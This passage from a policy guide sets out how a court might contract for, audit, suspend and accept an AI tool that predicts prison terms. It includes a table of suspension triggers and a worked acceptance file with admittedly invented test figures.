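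The contract should require the supplier to deliver the version the court tested, announce changes in advance and disclose faults when it finds them. It should also state who is liable for a data breach or a system failure, as CEPEJ recommends. Someone other than the supplier should also test the product. Learned Hand's maker says it tests for bias and accuracy, but CalMatters reports that it has published no results.

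An independent auditor can examine the training data and the model under a duty of confidentiality. This gives the court some protection when a trade secret prevents the parties from examining them. The court should choose and pay the auditor, and publish the findings.

An injured defendant should not have to work out whom to sue. CEPEJ advises that the state take responsibility for harm caused by judicial errors or failures of generative AI. Under this approach, a man who spent two extra months in prison would claim compensation from the state, which could then recover the money from the supplier if the contract allows it.

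### When to suspend the tool

Public bodies have abandoned predictive tools, but sometimes only after using them on people. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes a Los Angeles police programme that listed "chronic offenders". The police shut it down after a 2019 audit found that almost half of those listed had at most one arrest for violent crime. Chicago's police stopped using a model that predicted involvement in shootings the same year, partly because its scores were unreliable. A court should decide what would make it suspend its tool before it starts using it, because it may be reluctant to admit a mistake later.

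| Event | What stops | What allows a restart |
|---|---|---|
| An amendment to a covered offence takes effect | Predictions for that offence | The tool passes new test cases written by lawyers |
| The highest court issues a leading precedent on a covered offence | Predictions for that offence | The supplier removes outdated rules and the tool passes new test cases |
| The supplier changes a model, a prompt or the statute library | The whole tool | The court repeats its tests on the new version |
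| Monitoring confirms a fall in agreement or a drift in predicted terms | Predictions for the affected charge | The court finds the cause and a new sample meets the requirement |
| The software fails to save part of a case record | The whole tool | The supplier repairs the fault and the court checks recent records |
| Someone finds that an invented fact may have affected a sentence | The whole tool | The supplier corrects the cause and the court reviews earlier cases |

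The auditor and any judge who uses the tool should be able to suspend it, but only the committee should restart it. An unnecessary suspension does little harm if the court keeps enough staff and time to work without the tool, because judges can sentence without a prediction. Suspending it too late can add months to a defendant's time in prison.

Suspending the tool does not help people already sentenced. If the tool began counting drug-treatment orders as convictions on 1 March, the court should search its records for every case since then in which this happened and notify the defendants. The court can do this only if its records contain the drafts and the extracted facts, which is another reason to keep them after the appeal period ends.

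### A worked acceptance file

Suppose a court is considering a tool that predicts prison terms for theft. Each judge would enter a provisional term and then see the prediction. Before testing, the court writes down what it requires. It then runs a shadow trial on 400 theft cases, tests the tool on edited case files, and tests it with the court's own judges. All figures are invented.

| Question | Requirement | Result | Entry |
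|---|---|---|---|
| Does the judge decide first? | The software hides the prediction until the judge enters a term | It does so in every test | Pass |
| Did the tool receive realistic documents? | Indictments saved before the hearing | All 400 | Pass |
| How large are the errors for terms up to three years? | At most two months on average | 1.6 months in 391 cases | Pass |
| How large are they for longer terms? | At most six months on average | Only nine cases | Unknown |
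| Does the checker stop invented facts? | At least 45 of 50 flawed drafts | 31 of 50 | Fail |
| Does the term respond when the amount stolen crosses a threshold? | At least 57 of 60 edited cases | 58 of 60 | Pass |
| Does it ignore irrelevant facts? | At least 196 of 200 edited cases | 197 of 200 | Pass |
| Did the written reasons drive the prediction? | The term responds to edited reasons | The supplier did not allow the test | Unknown |
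| Does the tool apply the old law to older thefts? | 29 of 29 test cases | 17 of 29 | Fail |
| Do judges reject wrong predictions? | At least 75% | 78 of 100, give or take eight points | Unknown |
| Can the court replay a case on appeal? | The supplier keeps each version until appeals end | It may withdraw a version after 30 days | Fail |
| Can the defence test the prediction? | Full tool record and reruns before sentencing | The court has adopted the rule and installed a computer | Pass |

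The tool has six passes, three fails and three unknowns. The court should consider whether each fail or unknown affects the proposed use, rather than add up the results, and should treat an unknown as a fail until someone resolves it.

Limiting how the software is used addresses some of the problems. Staff can check the date of each theft and exclude those committed before the latest amendment. The software can withhold its prediction whenever the judge's provisional term exceeds three years. It can also show the predicted term without the written reasons, because nobody knows whether those reasons led to the prediction.

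Even with the reasons hidden, an invented conviction could still lengthen the predicted term, so the supplier has to improve the checker. The contract also needs a new clause on keeping old versions. The result for judges meets the requirement, but the true rate could be as low as 70%, so the court needs to test more files. A court that follows CEPEJ's stricter passage on deprivation of liberty could not show a judge a predicted prison term at all, so it would also change the first entry to a fail.

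The committee therefore refuses live use and extends the shadow trial for six months, during which no judge sees a prediction. It records the version tested, the reasons for each entry and the date of the next decision.
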